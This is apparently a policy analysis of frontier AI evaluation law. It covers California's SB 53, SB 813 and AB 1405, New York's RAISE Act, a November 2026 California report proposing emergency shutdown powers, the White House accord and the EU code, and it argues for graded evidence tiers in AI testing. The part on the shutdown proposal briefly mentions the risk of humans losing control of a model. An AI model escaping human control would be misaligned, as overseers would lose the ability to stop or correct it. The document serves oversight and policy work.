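SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It imposes stricter duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks and use third parties to do so. When they release a new model, they must summarise the assessments they carried out, the results and how far outside evaluators were involved.

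The law sets no standard for the quality of those assessments, but it makes the developer's own framework binding. As Kodama and Chen note, a developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. If a framework promises an outside tester 20 days of access, giving the tester only four would be a violation. A violation is much harder to prove when the framework promises only "appropriate testing", so developers have a legal reason to keep their promises vague.

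The developer decides whether to release the model, and California's Attorney General can seek penalties afterwards. Large developers regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but a California Assembly analysis lists the requirement among the provisions removed to address opposition.

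New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to California's SB 53, but with more detailed frameworks and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53.

### California's laws on AI auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws on AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, covers independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. According to the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to develop the criteria for recognising them. Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending IVOs for failures such as misrepresentation, poor record-keeping and ignoring appropriate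 standards.

The law does not require anyone to hire an IVO and expressly creates no duty to undergo an audit before releasing a model. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that the system went through an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

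SB 813 was originally much stronger. The successive versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the bill at first gave developers of certified models a legal presumption of reasonable care, which an injured person would have had to rebut. A later version required the state to develop standards for assessing AI systems. Legislators dropped both provisions. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the bill at one stage also distinguished audits of compliance with state law from audits that used an "advanced safety standard". This sorted audits by the standard applied rather than by the strength of the evidence, so it only slightly resembled a system of tiers.

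Under the final law, a "covered" audit assesses the controls that a developer needs to comply with state law. For a large developer, these could include its own framework under SB 53. An IVO could therefore correctly find that the developer followed a weak framework, and a reader could mistake this for a finding that the model is safe.

The EU and California also define independence differently. The EU code requires outside evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. SB 813's criterion mentions only operational and management dependence. It allows the developer to pay the IVO at market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result and financial ties don't affect the IVO's judgement. An IVO that earned most of its income from one developer might therefore qualify in California but not in the EU.

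CIO Dive reports that the second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. According to a California Senate analysis of a 2025 version of the bill, the state wanted a way to identify reliable auditors in case a future law required audits.

### California's report of November 2026

That law may come soon. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked four experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, to help update California's AI safety laws. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the questions included whether to embed evaluators in AI companies and whether to set standards for an adequate audit. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. The Government Operations Agency wrote it in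 consultation with the experts and the Office of Emergency Services.

The report recommends that California set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and send the state unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The state would also consider assigning auditors itself, so that developers couldn't choose their own (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

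This would change who controls the evidence, but its quality would depend on the standards. If several IVOs wrote procedures for the same standard, one might require 5,000 prompts and another 200. A developer free to choose would have a reason to prefer the IVO that required 200. Assigning auditors would remove that choice but wouldn't make the two results comparable, so the state would also need to set common minimum requirements.

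The report also recommends that officials be able to shut down a model immediately on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk that humans will lose control of the model. Developers could challenge the order in court, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. Grading the evidence for each claim separately would be useful here, because three successful attacks on a simulated network can be compelling evidence that a model is able to attack but little evidence that an attack is imminent.

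None of this is law yet. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

### The White House accord

The main federal instrument is voluntary. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR reports. The pledge concerns the companies' safety practices, so an auditor could fulfil it by reviewing procedures without testing a model.

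Congress is also considering the Frontier Act, which would put testing requirements into federal law. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI supports the bill, and that the leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before deployment.

### Four texts against four criteria

| Text | Pre-registration | Replication | Stated scope | Statistical reporting |
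|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Not required | Not required | No statement required for each result | No specific measures |
| EU code of practice | Risk thresholds set before release, but no registered test plan | Results must be reproducible; outsiders usually run their own tests | Must state when the case for release would fail | Sample size and power given as examples |
| SB 53 | Only if the developer's framework promises it | Must disclose how far outsiders were involved | Must state the model's intended uses | Summary of results |
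| SB 813 | Left to future criteria | Left to future criteria; audits are voluntary | Left to future criteria | Applicants submit their metrics and methods |

The largest gap in these requirements is pre-registration. Under the EU code, a signatory must confirm its framework, including its risk tiers, no later than two weeks before a model goes on the market. By then, the signatory may already have most of the test results. It can also revise a threshold if it records how and why. The AI Office could therefore find out that a threshold had changed, but not how many set-ups the developer had tried before reporting one of them.

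The scope requirements are useful. A developer that must list the conditions under which its case for release would fail has to at least consider new tools, new users and stronger elicitation. But the list applies to the release decision as a whole, so a reader may still not know which conditions each test result depends on.

### Adopting tiers without new legislation

The EU could introduce evidence tiers under the present Act in several ways, the simplest being a common form for reporting results. Christoph (2026) proposes in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that the AI Office publish one covering the model version, the evaluators' access, the elicitation methods, the statistics, the hazards tested and the known limits. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could read the completed form and decide whether the test met its own standard. The AI Office could also add a grade for each claim, with reasons,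 as GRADE's raters do.

The code's safety margin is a more direct way to account for the strength of evidence. Signatories already have to allow for uncertainty in their assessments, so the AI Office could, without changing the code, publish guidance that recommends a larger margin when the evidence is weaker. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer's danger threshold is a 20% success rate on a set of hacking tasks and its model scores 14%. The guidance might recommend a margin of five percentage points for a registered result that outsiders have replicated, and ten points for an unregistered result from the developer alone. The model would then pass only with the stronger evidence.

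Technical standards would carry more legal weight. Under Article 55, a provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the duties that the standard covers. Christoph points out that European standards bodies are mainly writing AI Act standards for high-risk systems, not for general-purpose models. He also cites a proposal from RAND researchers for an EU task force on evaluation standards, whose aims would be internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability between countries. Such a task force could also define evidence tiers.

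In California, the agency could make recognition of independent verification organisations (IVOs) conditional on how they report evidence. It could require each IVO to state the exact claim it tested, grade the evidence for that claim and name a stronger claim that the evidence doesn't support. An IVO that repeatedly gave high grades to small, unregistered tests could then lose its recognition. These criteria could improve the audits that developers buy, but buying one would remain voluntary.

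SB 53 could give evidence tiers legal force in two less obvious ways. First, large developers must describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice into their frameworks. If a standards body published evidence tiers and a developer promised to use them, breaking that promise could lead to a fine. Second, the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. A recognised scheme would help the Attorney General judge such statements. For example, a developer's claim that its model "cannot" help with a biological weapon would be harder to defend as reasonable if its own evidence was in the lowest tier.

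Organizations outside government can also accredit evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators. That body could require all evaluators to use the same grades, but education's clearinghouses show that raters can disagree widely when they define the top grade differently.

### Changes that would need a statute

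A regulator can recommend tiers under existing powers, but it generally needs legislation to make a tier a condition of release. In the EU, the code binds only its signatories, and the Act lets a provider sell a model before the AI Office has reviewed its evidence. In California, legislators would have to replace the sentence in SB 813 that rules out compulsory audits, create the power to order a shutdown, and probably create the power to choose a developer's auditor.

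Independent replication may also need a statute because somebody has to pay for it. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. A tier that requires two independent evaluations could be unaffordable for most outside teams unless a law makes developers contribute to a common fund or grants free access.

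A law could also set different minimums of evidence for different decisions, such as a lower one for a short suspension than for a long ban. Guidance can't do this with the same force. California's proposed shutdown power has only one evidence threshold, which officials may be unable to meet until a threat is imminent.

### Should governments fix standards now?

Opponents argue that evaluation methods are too immature for the law. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett, testifying for the California Chamber of Commerce, called AB 1405 "premature" because auditors lack objective standards and a professional framework. She warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to audits of inconsistent quality and cause distrust.

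The history of benchmarks supports the concern. OpenAI has abandoned SWE-bench Verified as flawed, but if a law had named it, developers might still have to use it. Numbers in statutes can become outdated just as quickly. The experts who led work on the EU code assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have the AI Act's systemic-risk duties, but warned that hundreds of models might soon pass its threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations. The Commission can update the threshold without new legislation only because the Act gives it that power.

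Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. If an evidence tier required 300 prompts, developers might stop at 300 even when the harm was so rare that detecting it would take 30,000.

If no standard exists, a developer can call almost anything an independent audit. It could give a friendly firm three days and 20 easy prompts, then claim to have kept its promise of an independent audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, worries about tests meant only to reassure the public and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the risk to the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could effectively shop for a good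 rating. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators.

The companies that signed the White House accord have already promised to use outside auditors, but California's criteria for IVOs may not be ready until January 2028. Although Newsom has told agencies to speed up the work, companies could still spend a year or more publicising audits that nobody has defined. Bennett's testimony is a good objection to a registry without standards, but it doesn't justify delaying the standards.

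Strict standards could also leave too few auditors. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes laws on independent verification organisations, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. If only five qualified for a top tier, developers might wait months for a test, and those few teams might share the same blind spots. A regulator could partly avoid this by letting new evaluators qualify for one kind of test at a time, such as biology or hacking.

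Governments can already specify what an evaluation report must contain. They can require the exact model version, the number of independent trials, every set-up tried, the pass threshold, the date testers chose it, and the conditions they left untested. These details will matter whichever benchmarks replace the current ones. Requiring them would also have revealed that the friendly firm used just 20 prompts. Christoph similarly argues that reporting forms can be uniform even when evaluators use different methods.

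Named benchmarks, sample sizes and the minimums for each tier belong in guidance that officials can revise. The experts who drafted the EU code suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. That may be too slow for anything tied to a particular test, since SWE-bench Verified was released and abandoned within about two years.
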